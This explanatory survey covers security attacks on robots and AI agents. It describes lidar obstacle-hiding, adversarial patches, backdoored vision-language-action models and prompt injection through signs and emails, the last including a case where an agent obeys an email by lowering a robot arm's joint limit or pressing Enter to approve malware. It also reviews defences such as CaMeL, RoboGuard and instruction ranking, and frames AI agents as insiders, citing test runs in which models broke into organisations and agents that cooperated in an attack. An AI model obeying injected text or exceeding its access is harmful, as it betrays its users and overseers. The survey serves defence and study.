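A lidar, or laser scanner, sends out pulses of infrared light and times the echoes to measure distances. Early attacks added false points to the scan to create fake obstacles. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that removes real obstacles from the scan.

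One attack hides obstacles from a lidar scanner by exploiting two ordinary design choices. When one pulse returns several echoes, the scanner by default keeps only the strongest. The driving software then discards points within 40 or 90 centimetres of the scanner tested, depending on the software. A strong false echo that seems to come from right beside the sensor therefore replaces the genuine echo, and the software discards the false one, leaving a gap in the scan where the obstacle should be.

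The paper's best-known figure comes from a test in which a car carrying the scanner drove towards a traffic cone at about 5 kilometres per hour. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points in 92.7% of cases, and all of them in 83.6%. The team used a cone rather than a pedestrian for safety, although Surve and colleagues connect the 92.7% with moving pedestrians. In a separate test, the team hid a walking pedestrian from a stationary scanner.

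An attacker can hide a pedestrian without removing every point. In simulations of the attack on recorded street scenes, Baidu's Apollo driving software stopped detecting pedestrians once the gap was 3 degrees wide, although removing all their points required a gap of 8 degrees.

The attack also worked against programs that combine camera and lidar data. Three such programs detected between 63% and 80% of pedestrians before the attack, and 4% when it created a 4-degree gap in the lidar data, even though it left the camera images untouched. One of the programs, from the open-source driving system Autoware, confirms an obstacle only when the camera and lidar detections overlap by at least half, so an attacker only has to blind one sensor.

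### What makes an input adversarial

Let f be a model, x its normal input, y the correct output, and L a measure of the model's error. An adversarial input is x + δ, where δ is the change that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The budget ε limits the size of the change, for example to at most 8 of the 256 brightness levels for each pixel. Without a budget, the definition would be useless, because anyone can make a camera fail by covering it.

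In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which way to change each pixel to increase the error. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and must query the model repeatedly, or design the change on another model and hope it also works on the target. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) describes black-box attacks on a system that estimates a camera's position from recorded images. The system's accuracy fell even when the attack budget was small or only some of the images were altered. Changes to depth images did the most damage.

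To make changes like these, an attacker needs access to the image data inside the robot. An attacker with a printed patch doesn't need that access. The patch can cover only a small part of the scene, but it can have any colours there. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) traces trained patches back to work by Brown and colleagues in 2017. Their patch was relatively large and easy for people to notice. Later researchers made patches smaller or disguised them, which usually made them less effective.

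A patch on a wall has to keep working as the robot moves. Its image grows, shrinks and tilts, the light changes, and the printer doesn't reproduce the colours exactly. The attacker therefore maximises the average error over many simulated views:

maximise the average of L(f(t(x, δ)), y) over all views t

Each view t shows the patch in the scene at a different distance, angle and brightness. A pattern that works from only one position scores poorly on average, so the search favours patterns that work across many views. These patterns are still less effective outside the laboratory. Surve and colleagues cite stickers that fooled an object detector in 85.9% of video frames indoors but 40.2% outdoors.

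### Patches that mislead a robot about its position

Many robots navigate by tracking distinctive points, such as corners, from one camera frame to the next. The software uses the shifts in these points to calculate how the robot has moved and to build a map. This is called visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping).

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversary is on the Road*, disguised patterns of nearly identical dots in advertising posters. The robot's SLAM software selected the dots as distinctive points and then confused them with one another. The attacker needed to know which SLAM software the robot used and to film the location beforehand with similar hardware, but did not need access to the robot's camera.

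The paper reports localisation errors of "up to 713%", which matches one of its tests on a recorded drive, where the error rose from 3.25 to 23.20 metres, or 7.1 times the original. The researchers added the patches to that recording digitally. When they used printed patches and a small wheeled robot, the largest measured increase was 4.6 times, from 1.52 to 7.02 metres in a corridor, although two of the five SLAM programs lost track of the robot's position there altogether. Surve and colleagues describe a 5-centimetre patch that raised the error 7.3 times, but the patches in the original experiments were 12 to 40 inches (30 to 100 centimetres) wide, and the 20-inch ones had much less effect on the road than the larger ones.

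In a safety test, researchers stuck a 12-inch patch on a bin in a corridor 2 metres wide. The robot's map showed the straight corridor as curved, and the robot turned towards the wall. In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues used projected video instead of a fixed patch to mislead a drone.

### Small errors that topple a legged robot

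Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked a walking controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The controller had performed well in a difficult underground robotics competition. The team trained a second program, the adversary, to choose small errors that would make the robot fall. The adversary could alter the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees and its speed commands by up to half a metre per second.

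These errors made the real robot lose its balance on flat ground, and the team stopped the test before the robot hit the floor. When they limited the orientation error to 2 degrees, the robot stayed upright. Its normal estimation errors on a flat indoor floor reached almost 3 degrees, so the timing of the adversary's errors mattered more than their size. Surve and colleagues say this work caused falls in 87% of trials, but the paper does not contain that figure.

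The adversary found weaknesses that other tests missed. In simulations of a simpler controller, four standard push tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the adversary caused a fall every time. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics also had five minutes each to topple the simulated robot, and three succeeded.

This method is more useful for testing than as a practical attack. The adversary wrote its errors directly into the controller's inputs, whereas a real attacker would have to break into the software or bias the sensors with precise timing. The same method also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 robot whose controller used a conventional mathematical model of its motion, so the weakness is not limited to neural networks.

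### Patches against vision-language-action models

In a conventional robot, a programmer can inspect the list of detected objects before the planner uses it. A vision-language-action model maps images to movements without producing such a list, so an adversarial patch can affect the movement directly. White-box attacks, which use knowledge of a model's weights, are realistic because anyone can download the weights of some of these models, including OpenVLA.

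An attacker's simplest goal is to make the robot fail. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a patch attack on OpenVLA in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks. When the attacker had the model's weights, the attack succeeded in every run. Without them, it succeeded in 86.0% of runs with simulated patches and 79.3% with physical ones. For comparison, by the same measure the model failed in 23.5% of runs with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one. In a test on a real Franka arm putting a slice of bread into a basket, the arm froze when a printed patch came into view, resumed when the researchers removed it, and froze again when they put it back. This shows that the patch caused the freezing, but does not give a success rate.

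Keeping a model's weights secret may not offer much protection. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), researchers designed adversarial patches using one robot model and tried them, unchanged, on four others. LaWAM's success rate fell from 99.00% to 36.75%. Cosmos Policy's fell from 100% to 7% on benchmark tasks that the researchers had not used to design the patch.

Making a robot do something specific is harder than making it fail. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a test on an SO-101, a real robot arm, running a version of the GR00T model. Told to pick up a toy bee, the arm did so in all 15 trials without a patch. With a printed patch on the wall, it picked up a watch in 8 of 15 trials. An older type of patch achieved this in 4 of 15, but chance could easily produce that difference with so few trials.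 The researchers ran the model repeatedly while designing the patch. When they moved patches between variants of another model, the redirection worked at most 12% of the time.

So far, an attacker can disrupt a task without access to the robot's own model, but probably needs that access to choose the robot's action. Most of the evidence on whether attacks transfer between models comes from simulation, where glare and badly placed lamps do not affect the patch.

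### Backdoors in data and downloaded models

An attacker can plant a backdoor by contributing training demonstrations that pair a trigger with the wrong movement. The model learns this association along with the intended task. The attacker can also train a model that already contains the backdoor and offer it for download.

Some makers may improve a shared model through federated learning, in which each robot trains on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. Surve and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single malicious participant replaced the shared model with a backdoored one. The new model was as accurate as the original on normal tasks and achieved the attacker's hidden goal every time.

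The attacks worked less reliably on a real arm. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports tests of 200 trials on a Franka arm running the π0-fast model. The backdoor's trigger was meant to make the arm pick up fried chicken and put it in the rubbish bin in one version, and on a plate in another. The arm carried out the attacker's sequence in 50% of trials on average. Without the trigger, it completed only 60% of its normal tasks. A second type of backdoor worked in 20% of trials, and an adversarial attack that needed no access to training made the arm fail in 42.5%.

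Ordinary acceptance tests are unlikely to find a backdoor, because the testers do not know the trigger, which may be an everyday object.

### A cross-check between two sensors

Suppose a delivery robot moves at 1 metre per second and measures the distance to the nearest object ahead with both a lidar and a depth camera, ten times a second. In normal use, the two readings differ by a random error with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. A person is standing 1 metre in front of a wall. An attacker makes the lidar report the distance to the wall instead of the person, so the camera's reading is 1 metre shorter than the lidar's on average. The robot raises an alarm and stops if the camera's reading is shorter than the lidar's by more than a chosen threshold.

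If the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Chance of missing the attack in one comparison | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 0.1% | About 820 |
| 60 cm | 2.3% | About 49 |
| 80 cm | 16% | About 1 |

A robot that stopped 49 times an hour would be useless, and its owner would soon switch the check off. With the 60-centimetre threshold, requiring three alarms in a row before stopping would reduce false stops to about one every 11,000 hours of driving. The robot would still detect the attack within its first three comparisons 93% of the time, but it would travel an extra 20 centimetres before reacting.

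This calculation underestimates the rate of false stops because it assumes that each error is independent of the last. If a laser beam passes through a glass door and the camera detects the door, the sensors will disagree in every comparison. The maker has to measure the rate of false stops where the robot will work.

It also underestimates an attacker who knows the threshold. Such an attacker could shift the lidar reading by 50 centimetres instead of a full metre, and the three-alarm rule would usually miss it. The robot can allow for this by keeping a larger distance. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 50 centimetres to stop. With a threshold of 60 centimetres, it should start braking when the lidar reading is still at least 1.1 metres, plus an allowance for reaction time and random errors.

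A maker could avoid the threshold by always using the shorter of the two readings. An attacker would then have to manipulate both sensors to hide a person, but could stop the robot by creating a false obstacle in either one. Autoware's rule has the opposite weakness. For a robot among people, a reasonable compromise is to slow down when one sensor reports an obstacle and stop when the other confirms it.

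A cross-check requires a second sensor and computing time to compare their readings. It offers little protection against a coordinated attack on both sensors. Surve and colleagues point out that researchers rarely include such attacks when they test defences.

### Checking whether data are fresh and plausible

Freshness checks reject data that are too old or that the robot has already received. Each message carries a timestamp or a number that only goes up, and the receiver compares it with the last one. These checks are needed even with encryption, because an analysis of DDS Security cited by Surve and colleagues found that an attacker could still inject old messages. A freshness check adds almost no overhead and also catches accidental delays, but it will not catch a false signal that reaches the sensor in real time.

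Plausibility checks look for data that the real world is unlikely to produce. The lidar attack leaves an empty slice in the scan, so Cao and colleagues tested a program that reports any gap wider than 1 degree. It detected every attack in 3,000 synthetic scans and 611 scans from their own equipment. It was correct 99.98% of the time on more than 7,000 normal street scenes.

At ten scans a second, that accuracy would still mean about seven false alarms an hour, though this estimate is rough because it rests on only one or two errors in the street scenes. The check took 7.9 milliseconds per scan on a server processor, which is within the 100 milliseconds between scans, but a robot's smaller computer may need longer. A more elaborate check, which looked for shadows without objects, detected 91.2% of attacks but also raised an alarm in 17.5% of normal scenes.

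Two existing defences had failed against the same attack. One, which also looked for suspicious shadows, detected none of the cases in which all the obstacle's points were missing. The other, CARLO, made the attack slightly easier. To hide a pedestrian from the detector, the attacker needed an average gap of 2.7 degrees with CARLO and 3.34 degrees without it. The designers of both defences had expected attackers to add or move points, and CARLO sometimes discarded the few genuine points that were left.

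The gap check could fail in the same way. Cao and colleagues tested it against their original attack, not against an attacker who knew about the check and filled the gap with believable points. They acknowledge that it does not work against attacks that add false points. It is still worth having because it is simple software that needs no new hardware.

Chen and colleagues propose a plausibility check for camera navigation. It detects areas with unusually dense texture, such as their dotted posters, and gives unreliable points less weight when calculating the robot's position. An attacker who knew this could try a sparser pattern, but that might make the poster less effective.

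### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks to the model's training. The developer looks for the weights θ that give the smallest error under the worst permitted change:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner search makes this expensive. If the developer takes ten steps to find each attack, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation.

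Shi and colleagues provide the best evidence of a benefit. They retrained the ANYmal controller in simulation, with a 5% chance that the adversary would replace the random disturbances. They then trained a new adversary against the improved controller. It failed even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and the real robot also stayed upright while someone pushed it. The robot followed speed commands about as accurately as before, with the average error changing by no more than 0.008 metres per second.

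Training a robot to withstand one attack does not automatically protect it from others. In another of the team's simulations, a simpler controller trained to withstand pushes to one side fell when a new adversary pushed it to the other. A second round of training fixed this weakness, but the method cannot prove that none remain. Too many attacks in training can also make a robot overcautious.

There is less evidence for vision-language-action models. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, developed an adversarial patch that disrupts the match between a model's internal representations of the image and the instruction. They report that their defence reduced the resulting failures in simulation.

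### Guarantees within a budget

Certified robustness provides a proof that no change to the input within a set limit can alter the model's answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

Randomised smoothing, a common method, adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each copy, and takes the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives that answer with probability p, no change to the image smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

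With pixel values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed limit is 0.58. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.7, because the pixel has three colour values. So the guarantee covers faint noise across the whole image, but not a patch that turns even one pixel from black to white.

Other methods defend against patches. One divides the image into pieces, has the model classify each piece separately, and counts the votes. If a patch can touch at most k pieces, it can change at most k votes, so it cannot change the winning answer if that answer leads by more than 2k votes.

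Both methods require running the model many times for each image. They also work better for a question such as "Is there a person ahead?" than for a robot arm's continuous movements, which depend on the whole scene. A maker will therefore probably gain more from certifying a separate person detector than from trying to certify the entire vision-language-action model.

### Checking where a model came from

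Provenance checks apply the signatures used for firmware to models and training data. The developer also records who supplied each part of the training data and which version of the data was used to train each model. Hashing a model to check its signature adds little time to a robot's update. A model with seven billion two-byte weights takes up 14 gigabytes, which can be hashed in 14 seconds at one gigabyte per second.

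Digital signatures have long been used for other software and work as well for models. They prevent an attacker from replacing a model on its way to the robot. Records of the training data help a developer find every model trained on data that later prove to be poisoned. But a valid signature does not make a model harmless, since its publisher may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned data.

Backdoor scanning examines the model itself. For each possible answer, one type of scanner searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that answer on almost any image. If one answer needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model may contain a backdoor. The search is practical for a model that chooses among ten kinds of object, but much harder for one that controls an arm, because the attacker's goal may be a long sequence of movements that the scanner would have to guess.

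An attacker who knows about the scanner can also choose a trigger it isn't designed to find. A scanner that searches for small pixel patterns may miss an ordinary household object used as a trigger and seen from many angles. If a maker can't account for a model's training data, a clean scan is weak evidence that the model is safe, and the robot will depend more on speed and force limits enforced outside the model.

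## Keeping untrusted text and speech from becoming commands

A robot with accurate sensors and a model free of backdoors can still take orders from a stranger. If someone tapes a written order to a wall, the camera and the model may both work correctly in recording and reading it, but the robot makes a mistake if it acts on the order.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker changes the task before it reaches the robot, for instance by breaking into the queue that holds its jobs. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves the user's task unchanged but puts text where the robot will read it, such as on a notice or an appliance label. Indirect injection can also reach an email agent through messages, web pages and shared documents.

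### One input for orders and everything else

Programmers solved a similar problem for databases. A program can send the database a command with a gap for a customer's name, then send the name separately. By the time the name arrives, the database has already interpreted the command, so nothing typed in the name field can change what the command does. Unitree's robots lacked this kind of protection when they inserted Wi-Fi details into a system command.

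As with the email agent, a language model receives instructions and documents as one text. It processes this text as a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and computes each new token from the whole sequence. Markers show where the user's turn and any document begin, but these markers are also tokens, and they work only because the model learned in training to follow them. No code prevents a sentence in a document from influencing the output as strongly as a sentence from the user.

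Images enter in much the same way. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe a model that takes an image I and a written instruction p as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

Here f_v and f_t convert the image I and the instruction p into the same kind of numerical representation, and the language model f_l combines them to produce the output y. Nothing in the formula gives the instruction more authority than a sign in the image.

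Not every sign works. In one test, a driving system based on GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians although someone held up a sign reading "Proceed", but it drove on when the researchers changed only the sign's colours. They then searched systematically for effective wording and appearance. In the best cases, their signs succeeded in 95.5% of simulated trials and at least 87% of trials with a real robotic vehicle.

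Ignoring all writing would also be unsafe. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers told a small robot arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, and the arm's model ignored a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. In another trial, an artwork containing the words "stop look around" made it refuse a legitimate request. A filter that judged whether text was relevant to the task corrected both mistakes, but an attacker would deliberately write something relevant.

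### Authenticating who may command

A maker can protect typed orders with the same keys used for pairing. The user's phone signs each order together with a number that it never reuses. The robot checks the signature, the number, and whether this user may give this order. Someone who breaks into the job queue can then delete orders but cannot forge or alter them, which stops direct injection there. Like pairing, signing fails if an attacker controls the phone.

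Speech is harder to authenticate. A robot can compare a voice with stored samples, but a recording or a cloned voice may pass, and background noise may make the robot reject its owner. A hospital robot also has to serve people whose voices it has never heard. Tying authority to an object is more reliable. The object could be a staff badge held against the robot or a phone with a button that the user presses while speaking.

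The maker can then restrict commands according to their consequences. Anyone may say "stop", staff with a badge may change the destination, and opening a locked compartment requires confirmation on a paired phone. If anyone can say "stop", the maker must accept some false alarms like those Steinberg and Gal provoked.

All this is ordinary access control, which banks and office buildings have used for decades. It doesn't protect against instructions on a sign, which has no account to check, or in the plumber's email. The agent may know for certain that the plumber sent the email, but the user only asked it to read the invoice and didn't authorize it to follow the plumber's instructions.

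### Labelling sources and training models to rank them

The program around a model can label each piece of text by its source. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions a Microsoft technique called spotlighting, which sets untrusted input apart. One version puts a special character between all the words of an untrusted document, which marks the text as untrusted throughout and not only at the start.

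A model can still ignore a label in its input. If ordinary code outside the model keeps the label, that code can enforce a rule, such as refusing a payment to an account number that came from an email.

Developers also train models to rank instructions. The developer's standing instructions come first and the user's request second, while text from tools, web pages or cameras has no authority. During training, the model receives tasks in which a lower-ranked source contains conflicting instructions, and is rewarded for completing the real task without following them.

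OpenAI automates this with a program called GPT-Red, which generates new injections as the model learns to resist the old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's safety tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra followed the ranking in 99.99% of tests in which users tried to override higher instructions. It resisted 99.79% of injections hidden in third-party content, up from 96.23%. OpenAI wrote both the attacks and the defence, so these results are limited evidence of how well the model would resist attackers with different ideas.

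Training on more attacks does not necessarily help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained copies of a small model on the output of two attack programs. New attacks succeeded against the copy trained on 7,132 successful attacks in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with at most 11 for the copy trained on 4,282. The test was small, but three of the researchers' four comparisons showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that the larger collection consisted mostly of reworded versions of a few tricks.

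The PIPETTE method rewards an attack program for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks. The defence did not reduce performance in normal use, where one model completed 64.95% of its tasks, compared with 61.86% before.

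Other defences interfere much more with the agent's work. Under one attack, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE, but it discarded whole documents, and the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. Attackers may also be able to keep an agent from working when they cannot steer it. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, attackers hijacked only 8.4% of the model Claude Haiku 4.5's runs, but its task completion fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

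### Planning before reading

The CaMeL design (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Suppose the user again asks an agent to find the plumber's invoice and pay it.

A planning model receives only this request and the list of tools. It writes a short program to find the plumber's latest email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. To extract the amount and account number, it passes the email to another model, which has no tools and must return its answer in a fixed format. The software tags each answer with its source, and anything computed from that answer inherits the tag. Before each use of a tool, the software checks the tags against written policies. A policy might allow the payment only if the account number matches one the user has saved, and otherwise require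 the software to ask the user.

Text in the email can't add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the email. It can still supply a false account number, which is why the tags and policies matter. The tags and policies protect less if the user approves every request out of habit.

On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% completed by an undefended agent. CaMeL suits requests whose steps are clear in advance, but not requests like "do whatever my manager's email asks", where the untrusted text has to determine the plan.

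Tracking data by source, known as information flow control, is much older than language models. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft has built its own version for agents, called FIDES.

Robots are harder to divide this way because they have to replan as the scene changes. A maker can give the planning model a list of facts, such as "door closed", instead of the raw text in the camera image. A vision-language-action model takes in the camera image directly, so the maker can't make this substitution.

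### Checking a robot's plan against rules

A plan checker lets the robot's model propose any plan, then inspects the plan before the robot moves. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues built one called RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025).

RoboGuard first uses a language model of its own to turn general safety rules into specific ones. This model receives the designer's rules, a description of what the robot can do, and the robot's map of rooms and objects. It never sees the user's request, so a hostile user has no direct way to talk it round. From a rule against hazardous areas and a map that shows a building site in region 3, it might conclude that the robot must never go to region 3. It writes each conclusion φ in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen, and joins them:

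φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a plan has to satisfy every rule.

RoboGuard uses ordinary code to check the proposed plan. The code converts the safety rules, φ_safe, into a state machine and writes the plan as a list of actions w₁, w₂, …, w_T. Starting from an initial state q, it applies q ← δ(q, wᵢ) for each action, where δ gives the next state. If the final state is safe, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with behaviour that satisfies the rules.

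RoboGuard provably blocks every plan that breaks its safety rules, φ_safe, but those rules may not cover every danger. Its failures occurred when its language model wrote inadequate rules, for example when it needed to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

The simulated tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit, with 210 trials per attack. The most effective attack succeeded in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state, its success rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2%. In tests of 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot, the same kind of attack always succeeded without RoboGuard and never with it.

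RoboGuard blocked no safe tasks, but the test on the real robot included only ten of them. A checker that wrongly blocked one safe task in four would still allow all ten about 6% of the time.

These attacks came from hostile users, not from signs. The source of a bad plan should not matter, because the checker examines the plan itself. However, a sign can put a false entry on the robot's map, which a user's request cannot do, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard fails if the map is badly wrong.

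### A sign near the medicine store

Suppose a hospital robot is taking blankets to Ward 4. Someone has taped a notice to the corridor wall telling delivery robots to go through the medicine store, which the hospital's map marks as restricted.

In an undefended robot, software reads the notice and adds its words to the model's input, alongside the task and a list of rooms. The model treats the notice as information from the hospital and plans a route to the medicine store and then to Ward 4. The navigation software checks the route for obstacles and finds none. The robot's pass opens the door, and whoever put up the notice can follow the robot in.

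In a defended robot, a nurse's device signs the task, which names Ward 4 as the only destination. The software stores the notice with the label "camera, unverified". Text with this label may make the robot slow down, wait or ask for help, but it may not add a destination. If the model puts the medicine store in the plan anyway, the software rejects that stop because the nurse did not request it. A separate rule checker, whose only rule is that the robot must never enter the store, rejects the plan at its first movement. The robot then takes its usual corridor or calls a nurse.

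The two checks catch different problems. If the notice sends the robot to Ward 6, which isn't restricted, the rule checker allows the trip, but the software still detects that the destination did not come from the nurse. If someone steals the nurse's device and orders a delivery to the medicine store, the signature and the destination match, and only the rule checker rejects the order.

Neither check stops a false "wet floor" sign from delaying the blankets. Both checks would fail if the robot identified rooms by reading door signs and someone put a Ward 4 sign on the medicine store. The robot should therefore get its position from a stored map and its own sensors, although these are vulnerable to the attacks on sensors and SLAM.

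### How often attacks succeed

A success rate for prompt injection attacks means little without the number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model, which Anthropic released in late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would almost always succeed, so some tasks must be much harder to attack than others.

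The type of attacker also matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation beforehand, which real attackers rarely can, but their skills varied widely.

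Most figures for newer models come from the models' makers or from the security company Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Gray Swan results from Anthropic's system card, and VentureBeat gives rates for two earlier Claude models. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), Sun and Zhang tested GPT-6 models that controlled a simulated robot arm through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

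| System | Attempts | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hidden instructions | 1 | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5, general agent tasks | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark, same test | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03%; 2.09% with extra safeguards | VentureBeat |
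| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6%; 57.1% at 200 with extra safeguards | VentureBeat |
| GPT-6 models controlling a simulated robot arm | 1 per case | 82% to 91% | Sun and Zhang |

The rows do not form a ranking. The coding result for Opus 4.8 comes from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that Shade inserts an injection into a recorded agent session and checks whether the model carries out the attacker's goal in its next turn. The report warns that Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, so comparisons with other companies' models are uncertain.

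GPT-6 Astra appears in both the top and bottom rows, with very different results. OpenAI measured a failure rate of 0.21%, while Sun and Zhang's attacks succeeded in 9 or 10 of 11 cases, depending on how much reasoning they allowed the model. None of the models they tested refused a task or asked for confirmation.

The cases probably explain much of the difference. In one, an email falsely stated that a joint could turn only 40 degrees, and the agent changed the limit in the robot's settings from 320 to 40. The change looks like a helpful correction, not an attempt to take over the agent, but it restricts the arm in every later task. In another, an email asked the agent to press Enter on a real keyboard while the screen showed a request to install malicious software. By pressing the key, the arm could give the approval that the agent's software reserves for a person.

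Eleven handwritten cases are too few to estimate a failure rate for robots in use, and Sun and Zhang's five trials on a real arm did not include injection. The result still suggests that resistance learned on emails and web pages may not carry over to a robot's settings, drivers and surroundings.

### Better training or limits in the design

In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, Anthropic says it wants agents to be able to handle valuable tasks without significant risk from prompt injection, which it calls "far from a solved problem". The post reports that 1.4% of an adaptive attacker's attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 in a browser with new safeguards. Progress has since been fast. The rate for Opus 5 was zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If rates keep falling, prompt injection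 could become like card fraud, which banks limit and insure against but don't eliminate.

But card fraud is tolerable partly because banks can notice patterns and reverse payments. Injection is harder to notice. Dziemian and colleagues counted most attacks as successful only if the agent's final answer hid what had happened, and people still found 8,648 successful attacks. Some of the attack strategies worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. An attacker who finds such a strategy can reuse it against every copy of a model, so failures may not be spread thinly across users the way accidents are. Even if they were spread evenly, Astra's 0.21% attack success rate would mean about 2,100 successful attacks per million hostile messages. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

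Limits built into a system's design can hold however persuasive the text is or however many times an attacker tries. CaMeL's planning model, for example, cannot follow an instruction in an email because it never receives the email. This assurance is narrow because it depends on people writing suitable policies, and the design prevents the system from completing some tasks. RoboGuard's guarantee depends on a language model writing the right rules, and up to 5.2% of attacks got through because it wrote the wrong ones. A maker can avoid that weakness by writing the rules by hand for a few fixed prohibitions, such as a list of locked rooms.

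Present evidence suggests that training a model to ignore injected commands is enough protection for a software agent whose mistakes are minor and reversible, such as one that sorts a mailbox. A robot that can open restricted doors or change its own joint limits also needs ordinary code that checks those actions and limits what any accepted command can affect. Training is still useful for such a robot because no one can write a rule for every harmful action. A model that ignores most injections also triggers the checks less often, so staff have fewer false alarms to dismiss.

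## Limiting what an AI agent can reach

Passwords and firewalls keep out people who lack access. They won't stop an email agent from obeying a payment instruction hidden in an invoice, because the agent already has access, much like an employee deceived by a fraudster.

### An insider with thousands of copies

Martin and Mercer (2025) apply personnel security, which protects organisations from their own staff, to AI systems in *I'm Sorry Dave*. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition fits an AI equally well. Insiders can do more harm than outsiders because they have legitimate access, know how the organisation protects itself, and may have authority over others. An AI system often has access to far more information than any one employee because organisations install it to process information in large volumes.

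An insider may do harm without meaning to if an outsider manipulates them, much as prompt injection manipulates an agent. Most known human insiders became harmful only after joining, so checks at hiring would have missed them. An agent can likewise change after deployment, when it takes in new data or when well-meaning developers keep adjusting its instructions. Its access may also grow. Employees often keep old access rights when they change jobs, which security staff call privilege creep, and an agent could persuade a manager that it needs more access to finish a task.

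Martin and Mercer recommend that an organisation examine an AI model's documentation and test results before deployment, as an employer examines a CV. After deployment, they recommend monitoring the agent's behaviour and having models from different vendors check each other's work. They admit that the evidence on insider risk is "flimsy" for both humans and AI.

The comparison fails when it comes to numbers. A company hires people one at a time, but it can start a thousand copies of an agent within minutes, and rare misconduct then becomes a regular event. In a review of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which its models had broken into real organisations, or one in 23,501. An employee who did something similar once in 23,501 tasks might retire before the first offence. At 100,000 tasks a day, the same rate would produce about four offences daily. (The rate itself doesn't carry over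 to office work, because the runs were hacking exercises.)

Copies of an agent share its weaknesses, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. Martin and Mercer observed in 2025 that AI systems generally did not interact with one another, but in July 2026, hundreds of agents that were meant to work alone found each other and cooperated in an attack.

Some differences between AI agents and human employees favour the defender. A company can test an agent thousands of times before trusting it, which it could not do with a job applicant, and it can stop every copy without a disciplinary process.

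### The Hugging Face breach

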